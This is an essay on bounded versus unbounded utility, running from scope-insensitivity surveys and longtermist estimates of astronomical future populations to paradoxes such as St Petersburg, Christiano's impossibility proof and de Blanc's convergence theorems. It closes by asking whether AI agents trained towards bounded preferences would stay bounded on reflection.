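After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired economists to examine contingent valuation, a method that prices environmental damage by asking people what they would pay to prevent it. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson et al., 1992) describes a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta. The shoppers read about migrating birds that die after landing in ponds of waste oil, and about a plan to cover the ponds with wire nets. The nets would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 deaths a year, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Each shopper saw only one version and wrote down how much their household would pay for the nets.

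The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in all three groups. Saving a hundred times as many birds raised the average by only 10%, a difference small enough to be chance. Even if payments had grown only logarithmically, as ln(1 + n), an average of $80 for 2,000 birds would have become about $128 for 200,000. The survey would probably have detected that $48 rise, which is more than three times the standard error of the difference between the two groups (about $15). Taken at face value, the first and last averages fit a bounded function with a saturation scale of roughly 800 birds.

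Few of the shoppers would probably stand by such a preference. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, pointed out in a foreword to the 2010 edition that people in a shop see the alternatives side by side, whereas each person in the survey saw only one of the three levels of harm. He cited later work in which people who could compare several levels responded more to the differences.

There are other reasons for caution. The main analysis left out 29% of the answers, including protests, blanks and extreme sums. Exxon also stood to gain from evidence against the method, although the researchers say it did not influence their choice of studies or how they ran them. Answers also evidently depend a lot on how the question is put. In a companion survey about oil spills, 34% of people agreed to pay $1,000 when the question named that sum, but only 3% offered as much when they had to name their own.

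People also responded weakly to size in the companion survey, where they offered no more to reduce the harm from all oil spills than from small ones alone. Economists still disagree about what such results mean. According to the OECD, contingent valuation remains controversial despite thousands of studies, and a much-cited 1994 critique of it focused on scope insensitivity.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that compassion is strongest for a single identifiable person and fades as victims become statistics, which he calls psychic numbing. His claim is about hedonic responses, so it doesn't settle what people would choose if they thought about the numbers.

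### How bad people think extinction would be

The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills most people, and one that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between the first two, but he thought it was between the last two, because killing everyone also prevents all future human lives.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this by asking people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Nearly everyone ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those who did then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The table shows how many chose the second, meaning they found extinction uniquely bad.

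| Version of the question | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people sterile but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

Without a prompt, most people apparently thought about the immediate victims. The first step has four times as many victims as the second, so someone who values every living person equally and forgets about the future would also choose the first. The majority answer is therefore not evidence that concern levels off. The reminder about long-term consequences roughly doubled the minority in both countries, but it also suggested the answer, which may have influenced some participants. People who did better on a test of resisting the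 first answer that comes to mind were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

The researchers also questioned people who considered reducing existential risk their most important cause. An existential risk is a threat of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Of the 28 who saw the question without a prompt and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad.

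But this answer doesn't require unbounded utility either. A person's utility could depend on the total number of people who will ever live from now on, with a saturation scale of only a billion. If humanity recovers after losing 80% of its members, trillions of people may still follow, so this person's utility would be close to its maximum, whereas extinction would bring it to nearly zero. The survey distinguishes people who care about future generations from people who don't, but it can't show whether that concern has a limit.

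### From 10¹³ stars to 10³⁸ lives

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by delaying space settlement. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ stars. Advanced technology might extract 10⁴² computing operations a second from each star, and simulating a human mind might take about 10¹⁷ operations a second. That would be enough for 10²⁵ simulated people per star, or 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for every second of delay.

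For a more cautious estimate, Bostrom assumed that everyone would be biological and that an average star could support 10¹⁰ people. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ lives from being lived, over a thousand times the number of people now alive.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian who wants the greatest total well-being should put reducing existential risk before speeding up technological progress, even though these figures seem to favour faster progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could realistically change the date of settlement by years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of at least that length.

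*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) argues that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future. It compares spending on preventing extinction with a near-future benchmark, bednets that protect people from malaria. Bednets save a life for about $4,000, so $100 saves 0.025 lives on average. Money spent on preventing extinction slightly reduces the probability of extinction, and its value depends on how many people would live if humanity survived.

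Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10²⁴, which does not require much confidence that humanity will settle space. If biological humans filled the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶ future lives, so even a 0.01% chance of this adds 10³² to the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill also use two lower estimates. The lowest, 10¹⁴, assumes that humanity stays on Earth for a million years with ten billion lives per century.

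| Use of $100 | Cut in the chance of catastrophe | Lives saved if the future holds 10²⁴ | If it holds 10¹⁸ | If it holds 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing risks from AI | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Past tracking of asteroids | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |

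The first row has the largest numbers and the weakest evidence. Its numbers are based on the assumptions that there is at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and that a billion dollars would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports such estimates. On the lowest estimate of the future's size, bednets do better than pandemic preparation or further work on asteroids.

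### Where the ceiling disappears

Both arguments, in their simplest form, rest on three assumptions:

1. Every life of the same quality counts equally, including the lives of people who will exist only if humanity survives.
2. What a life adds does not depend on how many other people exist.
3. A chance p of saving n lives is worth p times as much as saving n lives for certain.

A value function can count everyone equally and still be bounded. For example, 1 − e^(−n/k) depends only on the number of people, n, but each extra person adds less than the last, and the total stays below 1. The second assumption rules out such functions by requiring every life to add the same amount v, however many came before it. Then n lives are worth nv, which grows without limit as n does. Bostrom calls this kind of valuation aggregative.

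He also points out that only part of what matters has to be aggregative. Perhaps some of the value of a large population lies in its diversity, which levels off as more people are added. The total value of n people is then D(n) + cn, where D(n) is the value of diversity, which never exceeds some limit, and c is the fixed value that each person adds. As long as c is greater than zero, the total has no upper limit.

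The second assumption removes the ceiling from value, but a utility function also has to predict choices between gambles. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, separates Bostrom's claim about how good large populations are from his claim about how to weigh risks. Someone could believe that 10²⁴ lives are exactly a trillion times as good as 10¹² and still choose between gambles by averaging a bounded function of that goodness. They could also treat very small chances as zero. The third assumption excludes both options and so carries the missing ceiling over from value to choice. (It also leads to fanaticism, the view that a tiny enough chance can still outweigh any modest certainty if the prize is large enough.)

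Without the first assumption, the numbers might never become astronomical. Bostrom considers the view that the only people who matter are those who exist now or will exist anyway. If none of them lives long enough to benefit from settling space, sudden extinction would deprive about six billion people of some 40 years of life each. He regards this as a very large disaster, but similar in scale to poverty and disease.

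### How small lessons can teach a principle without limit

People could reach all three assumptions without any unusually large reward. A child who comforts one crying classmate and ignores another may hear that the second is just as upset. Later the child learns that a lifeboat crew that can reach either five people or one should go to the five. The feedback is praise or guilt, and both are limited. But the feedback is about the choice, so its size doesn't limit how many people the lesson can apply to, just as a pupil's marks for addition don't limit the size of the numbers the pupil can add.

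These lessons also fit rules under which value levels off beyond the largest case the child has met. The rule "every life counts the same" doesn't level off, and it can be put into a few words. "Every" applies to a village and to a galaxy, and someone can understand the sentence without picturing either. Many people hear this rule from parents, teachers or preachers long before they have met enough cases to work it out.

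People who want to be consistent can then extend the rule to cases where their feelings give no guidance. The shoppers' average of $80 for 2,000 birds comes to 4 cents a bird. Raising the number to 200,000 added $8, or about 0.004 cents for each additional bird. Someone who gave both answers would have to explain why a bird is worth a thousand times less once 2,000 others are safe. If they found no reason, they might revise one of the answers. The same question arises about the billionth or trillionth person.

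People can also learn from small cases to weigh outcomes by their probability. For example, a thousand towns might each have to choose between saving one person for certain and taking a 10% chance of saving a thousand. If they all choose certainty, they save 1,000 people, whereas if they all gamble, about a hundred succeed and save about 100,000 people in total. Over many such choices, more people are saved by maximising the expected number of lives saved.

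This is the weakest part of the argument, because humanity can go extinct only once, so the results can't average out. A defender of expected value could appeal instead to the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, which apply even to a single choice, but an agent with bounded utility can also meet them. To conclude that they should maximise expected lives, a person must also decide that risk gives no extra reason to value the trillionth life less than the first.

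A principle also has to influence what people do. Letrouit (2023), in *The economics of innate rewards*, proposes an economic model in which choices depend on a weighted average of expected pleasure and a deliberate valuation of the likely results. The deliberate part can rest on moral values. In symbols, we could write

U = wR + (1 − w)M,

where R is pleasure, M is the deliberate valuation and w is the weight on pleasure. If R never exceeds 1 but M is the number of lives saved, U has no ceiling for any fixed w below 1. Letrouit adds that the weight shifts with hunger, stress and the difficulty of the decision, so the same person may follow the principle when planning a budget and follow feeling in a crisis. The model also allows deliberate valuation to change the brain's rewards, so that acting on a principle can itself become satisfying. It combines findings from other research, and no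 one has tested it on choices about astronomical numbers.

### Being rewarded for professing the principle

A rival explanation is that people profess the principle because they want the approval it wins them. Letrouit counts social interaction among the things humans naturally find rewarding, and lists lasting popularity, along with moral values, as a possible basis for deliberate choices. Someone in a community that admires concern for the far future can gain esteem by saying that 10²⁴ lives matter a trillion times as much as 10¹². That esteem is limited, so someone who wanted nothing else would have bounded preferences, for the same reason that some reward-seekers do.

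The two explanations predict different behavior. Someone who wants esteem should give less when donations are anonymous and change their mind when their friends do, whereas someone who has adopted the principle should keep applying it even when it makes them look foolish. Schubert and colleagues recruited supporters of existential risk reduction through a newsletter and social media groups devoted to such causes, so their survey cannot distinguish between these two kinds of people.

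Approval could also teach people the principle without becoming their goal, as reward can for a trained agent. Someone praised for telling the truth may keep telling it after the praise stops. If a group admires people for applying the unbounded principle correctly, even a member who cares only about esteem will follow it whenever the others are watching.

### How far the arithmetic governs choices

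Most people do not follow the principle even when they agree with statements that sound like it. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026), 63% of one American sample agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. When another sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

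People ranked it low even though they did not think extinction was nearly impossible. The median American put the chance this century at 5%, which amounts to 400 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, not counting future people. But the median respondent said the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to deserve top priority. Some people may doubt that anyone knows how to reduce the risk, although 92% thought humanity could reduce it at least slightly.

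Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In one experiment, participants first considered a risk to a city of a million people. This lowered the median chance of extinction at which preventing it would deserve top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but participants' priorities in direct comparisons with other issues hardly changed. In another, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by its size, and 85% solved at least two of three practice problems. On a scale from −3 to 3, where higher numbers favour preventing extinction over other issues, the trained group averaged −0.69 and the untrained group −0.68.

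These results support the critics who think explicit arithmetic is a cultural addition that leaves people's bounded valuation unchanged. The participants learned the calculation, but it had no visible effect on what they wanted. Coleman and colleagues offer other explanations, including that people didn't know how to apply the method to extinction or were already doing something similar. The results of 15 minutes of practice are also a poor guide to people who have thought about the argument for years.

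Whether the arithmetic is only a layer depends on whether it controls what someone chooses. A donor may feel no more for a trillion people than for a thousand, but still compare charities by expected lives saved and give to the one with the highest figure. Even if feelings determine how much this donor gives, the calculation determines where the money goes. Preferences are about what someone would choose, so the calculation is part of this donor's preferences even if it came from a book. The critics are right about someone who recites the calculation and then gives to whichever appeal is most moving.

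Few people have acted on the argument. Greaves and MacAskill noted in 2021 that only one major foundation made risks from advanced AI a key focus, and that it spent less than $30 million a year on them. Greaves and Tarsney write in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument for longtermism supports only a rather minimal version of the view, but that many people who write about longtermism or act on it hold a much more expansive one. Something else, perhaps other arguments or the influence of their peers, must be persuading these people.

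### How high a ceiling these donors could have

Even a donor who follows the calculation faithfully may have bounded utility. Suppose that the donor applies 1 − e^(−n/k) to the number of lives their money saves. Spending $100 on bednets then has an expected utility of about 0.025/k. Spending it on AI risk, with Greaves and MacAskill's figures, gives a 10⁻¹² chance of securing the future. If that future holds many times k lives, its utility is almost 1, and the donation has an expected utility of about 10⁻¹². The donor prefers to reduce AI risk when

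10⁻¹² > 0.025/k,

which means when k is greater than 25 billion lives. That is only about three times the number of people alive today, and the result is the same whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴.

The other causes need higher saturation scales because $100 changes the risk by less. If survival would certainly bring 10²⁴ lives, preparing for pandemics beats bednets once k exceeds about 125 trillion. For finding the remaining large asteroids, the threshold is about 80 quadrillion (8 × 10¹⁶), which is still less than a ten-millionth of 10²⁴. A donation to any of these causes shows at most that the donor's ceiling, if there is one, is high. To find out whether there is one, we would have to offer gambles with ever larger prizes or ask what the donor would do at every scale, as in the choice between n deaths and a near-certainty of 2n.

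### One believer and many trained agents

One person could refute the claim that limited reward signals make it impossible to hold an unbounded principle. They would have to understand that the principle covers every number, still endorse it after seeing where it leads, and use it to make some real choices. The published arguments don't quite prove that Bostrom, Greaves or MacAskill meets these conditions, because Bostrom addresses his conclusion mainly to utilitarians, and Greaves and MacAskill adopt total welfare and expected value partly as working assumptions. But anyone with an ordinary human brain who sincerely accepts both, for any number of lives, has an unbounded preference that they endorse on reflection.

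The example doesn't show that such a person always acts on the principle, or how common such people are. None of these surveys asked about prizes that grow without limit, so we can't use the 19% or 23% who found extinction uniquely bad to estimate how common they are. Those respondents may still put a limit on how good an outcome can be, and some of the majority may set no limit but have considered only people already alive when they answered.

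The human example is even less informative about how often training would produce this principle in machines. People who work on existential risk sought out the arguments and one another, whereas a developer chooses a model's training data and which answers earn reward. A robot trained only to stack boxes has no sentence like "every life counts the same" to generalise from, but a language model's training data contains that sentence many times, along with Bostrom's calculation and countless examples of people who ignore both. Which of these guides a language model's choices may vary by model and even by type of question.

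## Whether reflection would lead an agent back to bounded utility

An agent that reasons its way to a principle with no upper limit on utility, as some longtermists have, might later have to revise it. Several mathematical results show that unbounded utility leads to contradictions when gambles can have infinitely many possible prizes. If noticing this would make the agent give up unbounded utility, reflection would lead it back to bounded utility, for reasons unrelated to reward signals such as dopamine or graders' scores.

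### A gamble better than any of its prizes

In the St Petersburg gamble, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. In a version with lives, the gamble saves two people if heads comes on the first toss, four if it comes on the second, eight if it comes on the third, and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss j is 1/2ʲ and the prize is then 2ʲ lives, so the average number of lives saved is

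½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum grows without limit. An agent with the utility function u(n) = n therefore prefers the gamble to saving any fixed number of people for certain, even though every game that ends saves a finite number. The agent knows before the first toss that it would exchange any result for a new game.

An agent with the bounded utility function 1 − e^(−n/k), with k at one billion lives, values the gamble as much as saving about 30 people for certain. Raising k to 10³⁰ raises this figure only to about 100. The logarithmic agent, whose utility is unbounded, values the gamble at about four lives, but its expected utility becomes infinite if the prizes grow faster, for example as e^(2ʲ) lives. For any unbounded utility function, some version of the gamble has infinite expected utility, which cannot happen with a bounded function.

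### Christiano's proof

It is tempting to blame the paradox on the arithmetic of infinite sums. Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, reaches a contradiction without adding up any utilities. The proof doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles, or even that its preferences are transitive. It needs only three assumptions:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B while also preferring B to A.
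- Unbounded utilities: there is an endless series of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. In other words, the agent would always give up one outcome in the series for an even chance of the next one or the starting point.
- Dominance: replacing every part of a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better.

Suppose the starting point is saving nobody, and the outcomes in the series are saving 1, 3, 9, 27 people and so on. An agent that counts every life equally meets the second assumption, because a 50% chance of saving three people saves 1.5 on average, which is better than saving one for certain. The proof has five steps.

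1. Take a gamble G with a 1/2 chance of saving nobody, a 1/4 chance of saving one person, a 1/8 chance of saving three, a 1/16 chance of saving nine, and so on.
2. Replace each result with an even chance of the next result or nothing, as in the table.
3. Each replacement is an improvement, so by dominance the new gamble is better than G.
4. Work out the chances in the new gamble. The chance of saving one person is half of 1/2, which is 1/4. The chance of saving three is half of 1/4, which is 1/8, and the chance of saving nine is 1/16. The remaining chance, of saving nobody, is 1/2. The new gamble is therefore G.
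5. G is better than itself, which antisymmetry rules out.

| Chance | Result in G | Replacement | Average lives saved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nobody | even chance of 1 or nobody | 0, then 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 1 person | even chance of 3 or nobody | 1, then 1.5 |
| 1/8 | 3 people | even chance of 9 or nobody | 3, then 4.5 |
| 1/16 | 9 people | even chance of 27 or nobody | 9, then 13.5 |

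If X₀ is the starting point and X₁, X₂, X₄ and so on are the outcomes in the series, the fourth step is the equation

½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + … = ½(½X₀ + ½X₁) + ¼(½X₀ + ½X₂) + ⅛(½X₀ + ½X₄) + …

One reader objected that rearranging an infinite series is safe only if the series converges. But the proof rearranges probabilities, which add up to 1 and can be regrouped in any order, without ever adding up the values of the outcomes.

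The argument doesn't apply to a bounded agent because it violates the second assumption. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and the upper bound is M, no outcome is twice as good as one worth more than M/2, so the series has to end.

The contradiction gets worse if harms are unlimited too. Suppose a gamble has a 1/2 chance of saving one person, a 1/4 chance of killing three, a 1/8 chance of saving nine, a 1/16 chance of killing 27, and so on. If we add up the expected lives saved in pairs from the beginning, the first pair gives 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, the second gives 9/8 − 27/16 = −9/16, and every later pair is also negative, so the gamble looks worse than doing nothing. But if we leave the first term unpaired, we get +1/2, then −3/4 + 9/8 = +3/8, and every later pair is also positive, so the same gamble looks better than doing nothing. Christiano needs only a weaker form of dominance to get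 this contradiction, on which a mixture of gambles that are all better than some outcome must itself be better than that outcome.

Christiano considers giving up unbounded utilities by far the easiest way out, but adds that they describe our preferences, "so it's not clear we get to 'reject'" them. Yudkowsky is firmer in a passage that Christiano later quoted in the comments. Responding to the philosopher Vann McGee's argument that people with unbounded utilities could lose out through an infinite series of bets, Yudkowsky wrote that the utility function "is not up for grabs", and that he loves life without any upper limit. Christiano thinks it about as likely as not that people with unbounded utilities are in the same position as someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that no philosophical discovery will help them.

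His own preferences don't put him in this position. In the discussion of the proof, he wrote that a universe with 10³⁰ people might matter twice as much to him as one with 10²⁰, or hardly more, but could not plausibly matter ten billion times as much. He still thinks that within a given universe, twice as much flourishing is close to twice as good. Each life therefore counts for less in a larger universe. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, finds this consequence counterintuitive.

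### Keeping the troublesome gambles out

The proof assumes that an agent has preferences over every possible gamble. Scott Garrabrant, who also works on AI safety, replied in the comments on Christiano's essay that unbounded utility is harmless if extremely good and bad outcomes are unlikely enough. For example, suppose the chance of saving 2ʲ lives is 3/4ʲ instead of 1/2ʲ. The average is then 3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), or three lives, even though the prizes have no upper limit. An agent could consider only gambles with finite averages. Mixing any finite number of these gives another gamble with a finite average, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions require only finite mixtures. Soares similarly objected that the proof depends on mixing infinitely many gambles at once.

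This reply works only if the agent's beliefs stay within the safe set. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves a theorem showing that they do not if the agent gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. In the theorem, the agent's utility depends on what it perceives. If that utility is unbounded above in a way that a program can detect, the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. If it is also unbounded below in that way, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, so the agent cannot choose between policies by comparing expected utilities.

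Large numbers can have short descriptions. Suppose an agent halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in its description. Changing "10^10^10" to "10^10^10^10" adds three characters, or 24 bits, which makes the hypothesis about 17 million times less likely. But it raises the number from a 1 followed by ten billion zeros to a 1 followed by 10^10^10 zeros.

The full proof starts with a computable lower bound on the probability of each program. It then takes the largest number that any of the first j programs prints before stopping. As j increases, this number exceeds every computable function infinitely often, including the reciprocal of the probability bound. For each of these numbers, some environment fits everything the agent has seen so far and will give it at least that much utility. Infinitely many environments therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility,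 so the sum cannot converge. More experience doesn't help, because some of these environments agree with any finite record.

An earlier theorem, in de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, covers a simpler case in which the environment turns one number into another. It implies that a computable utility function gives finite expected utilities if and only if the function is bounded. *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?* tries to refute this with a small set of possible worlds in which an unbounded function gives finite expected utilities. However, the theorem assumes that the agent considers every computable environment that fits its observations, and the example does not meet this condition.

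De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the later result. The first is to use a utility function that no program can calculate, such as the length of the shortest program that would generate the agent's perceptions. This function has no upper limit, but its expected value is finite. The second is to consider fewer environments. The third is to let the agent care about something other than its perceptions. De Blanc considers the assumption that it cares only about perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, because it is like caring about how your family appears to you instead of about your family. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that cares about actual lives, but the same problem arises if the agent gives every computable world a positive probability and a program can count the lives in each. The fourth, which de Blanc suggests may be the simplest, is to bound the utility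 function.

A result about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, also favours a bound. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace AIXI's total reward with a general utility function over its whole history. To guarantee that a best policy exists, they require this function to be continuous, which here means that events make an arbitrarily small difference if they are far enough in the future. If there are only finitely many possible actions and percepts at each step, a standard theorem implies that any such function is bounded. An example of an unbounded function is the number of good days before the first bad one. After a million good days in a row, an agent could still gain any number more, so distant events can still make a large difference, and no finite utility for an endless run of good days can make the function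 continuous.

Christiano has a different objection to ruling out the troublesome gambles. People came to believe that the future might contain 10¹⁰⁰ lives by thinking about physics and technology, and the same kind of reasoning could lead them to consider far larger numbers. He thinks his own beliefs already imply an infinite expected number of happy people. Soares is less sure, and hopes that a better theory of how an agent should reason about its place in the world would make such huge gambles unlikely enough to avoid the problem.

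One could also allow only gambles with finitely many results, but Christiano doubts that this preserves the spirit of unbounded utility. If a child may one day face any of infinitely many decisions, each with finitely many possible results, then parents deciding how to raise the child already face infinitely many possible results.

### Giving up dominance or probabilities

An agent could keep unbounded utility and reject dominance instead. For example, it could treat all gambles with infinite expected value as equally good or impossible to compare. It would then not prefer a version of such a gamble in which every result was better. It would also not prefer a 99% chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble to a 1% chance, even if it would otherwise suffer a billion years of torture, because the expected value is infinite in both cases.

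Ignoring very small probabilities also conflicts with dominance, even for gambles with only a few outcomes. Suppose an agent ignores any chance below 1 in 1,000 and prefers a 1-in-600 chance of a great prize to a certain dollar. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets its choice or nothing. The chance of the great prize falls to 1 in 1,200, which the agent ignores, so it prefers the 50% chance of a dollar. The toss reversed the agent's preference even though it affected both options equally.

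Christiano suggests that anyone committed to unbounded utilities should consider the more drastic step of no longer describing uncertainty with probabilities. They could still have preferences about uncertain situations, but would need new methods to analyse them. Nobody in the discussion had such methods, and one commenter expected that none would be satisfactory. Christiano has since become more sympathetic to giving up dominance, though he still finds the consequences strange.

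### What a bound costs

Bounded utility has problems of its own. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show this with a series of trades. Suppose you can save a billion people for certain, or trade this for a 99.9% chance of saving ten billion. You can repeat the trade as often as you like, each time multiplying the number of lives by ten and the chance of saving them by 0.999.

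| Trades | Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 billion | 100% |
| 4 | 10 trillion | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁹ | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁹ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

Each trade looks reasonable, but someone who accepts them all gives up a billion certain rescues for almost no chance of saving anyone. Beckstead and Thomas call this recklessness, and it leads to fanaticism. A reckless agent would give its savings to a stranger who promised a large enough miracle, as long as it thought there was some fixed chance, however small, that the stranger could deliver whatever they promised.

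An agent that stops trading at some point is timid, meaning that it refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of success for a far larger prize. An agent with the utility function 1 − e^(−n/k), where k is a trillion lives, accepts four trades and then stops, with a 99.6% chance of saving ten trillion people. It would refuse a fifth trade even if the trade multiplied the lives saved by 10¹⁰⁰⁰ instead of ten. The only other option is to give up transitivity by accepting every trade while still preferring the original billion lives to the final gamble.

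Timidity could make the agent pass up large gains if the universe turned out to be much larger than it expected when its saturation scale was set. At ten trillion lives, the same agent has reached 99.995% of its maximum utility, so it would not accept an extra one-in-10,000 risk of losing everything to raise the number of lives to 10³⁶.

Beckstead and Thomas also point out that a timid agent's choices can depend on people it cannot affect. Suppose an agent's utility is n/(n + k), where n is the number of people who ever live well and k is a trillion. It must choose between adding a trillion such people for certain and a 30% chance of adding ten trillion. If no one else ever lives well, the certain option has a utility of 0.5 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.27, so the agent should choose the certain option. If it then learns that a hundred trillion people lived well in a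 distant galaxy long ago, the values become about 0.9902 and 0.9904, and it should choose the gamble instead.

The exponential function avoids this problem. Adding b people to every option multiplies each option's distance from the ceiling by the same factor, e^(−b/k), so the agent's preferences stay the same. Forethought notes that no other kind of risk aversion has this property and counts it as an advantage of CARA, because an AI with such preferences would not become more willing to take risks as it got richer.

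However, the exponential function has no lower bound, so utility falls faster and faster as outcomes get worse than the starting point. Forethought describes an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones, with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01p), where p is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. This AI would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. The blue paperclips can add at most 1 to its utility, while the red ones would subtract about 485 million, an expected loss of about 4.85.

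The St Petersburg problem then returns in reverse. Suppose an agent with the same function over dollars must toss a coin until it lands heads and pay $69.32 for each toss. It would pay about $139 on average, but its expected disutility is infinite, because the disutility of losing w dollars is e^(0.01w) − 1, which roughly doubles with each toss while the chance halves. If its debts had no limit, the agent would rather lose a million dollars for certain than play. An agent that cannot fall below some level of wealth has bounded utility in both directions and avoids the problem. However, if both benefits and harms can grow without limit, an agent cannot have all three of a ceiling, a floor and preferences that ignore people it cannot affect.

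There may be no comfortable position. Russell examined two arguments for fanaticism that rely on principles of this kind. He found that the general principles contradict fanaticism, while restricted versions support it, and he considers all the consistent views very strange.

### When physics sets the limit

Sandberg and Manheim's argument that the reachable universe can hold only finitely many representations suggests another way to avoid the problem. If only finitely many outcomes are possible, no real gamble can have prizes that grow without limit, so Christiano's proof does not apply. Suppose nobody can save more than 4 × 10⁴⁰ people, the number whose mass would equal that of the Milky Way. The prizes in the St Petersburg gamble then stop growing after 134 tosses, and the gamble saves about 136 people on average. An agent that values every life equally would rather save 137 people for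 certain than take the gamble.

This limits what the agent can attain, but across that whole range its preferences can still be exactly those of an agent with unbounded utility. Offered a choice between saving a billion people for certain and a 10⁻³⁰ chance of saving 10⁴⁰, it takes the gamble, which saves ten billion on average. The agent with k set at a trillion lives refuses the gamble. Both agents accept the same physics, and both options are physically possible, so the difference in their choices is not due to physics.

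If physicists found that the limit was a thousand times higher, the first agent would immediately value the larger prizes in proportion, while the second would hardly care. The agents also differ before any such discovery. If an agent that values every life equally gives a one-in-a-million chance to current physics being wrong about the limit, the larger outcomes could dominate its decision. A finite universe therefore prevents the paradoxes only for an agent that is certain the universe is finite and knows roughly how large it can be.

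### Whether a bounded agent would stay bounded

Reflection might also lead an agent away from bounded utility. An AI trained towards CARA preferences might later decide that they were irrational. Forethought argues that this is unlikely, because CARA has none of the usual defects of risk aversion. It satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, so the agent will not accept, one by one, a series of trades that leaves it worse off overall (a money pump). If its probabilities are also coherent, it will not accept a set of bets that guarantees a loss (a Dutch book).

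Many risk-averse agents would refuse a bet once but accept a hundred such bets together, because the results average out. On reflection, an agent like this might decide to take each bet after all. A CARA agent would not have this reason to change its mind. The economist Paul Samuelson discussed an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 prefers whichever option has the lower average of e^(−0.01w). That average is (0.135 + 2.718)/2, or about 1.43, for the bet and 1 for doing nothing, so the agent refuses. For independent bets these averages multiply, so a hundred bets give 1.43¹⁰⁰. The agent therefore refuses the whole set too, although it would gain $5,000 on average and have only about a 1-in-2,300 chance of losing money. The same multiplication applies when a hundred copies of the agent each face one bet, so the copies would not agree to start gambling.

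This shows that the agent's preferences are consistent across one bet and a hundred, but not that they are wise. Some people would regard refusing a hundred such bets as a good reason to abandon CARA. For gambles with finitely many outcomes, an agent with u(w) = w is just as consistent, since it satisfies the same four conditions and accepts both the single bet and the hundred. Consistency alone therefore gives neither agent a reason to adopt the other's utility function. Gambles with unlimited prizes do count in favour of a bound, but they favour CARA only if the agent's losses are limited too.

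Forethought's case for stability does not address moral arguments, which can persuade even a coherent agent to change its preferences. Suppose an agent applies the exponential function to lives, with k at one million. Once it has saved ten million people, it values saving one more about 1/22,000 as much as it valued saving the first. If asked what is different about that last person, it can answer without contradiction that its concern runs out. But if it also believes that every person matters equally, it has a reason to revise either that belief or the function, as the shoppers would have if they had noticed how little they offered for each additional bird.

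The agent could keep its bound and still hold that every life is equally good by saying that the bound expresses only caution about risk. The critic would then have to argue against the caution itself, and the two could disagree without either making a logical mistake. The critic could point out that the agent lets a person's claim to be rescued depend on how many other people it has already saved. The agent could answer that the alternative is to stake millions of certain rescues on tiny chances.

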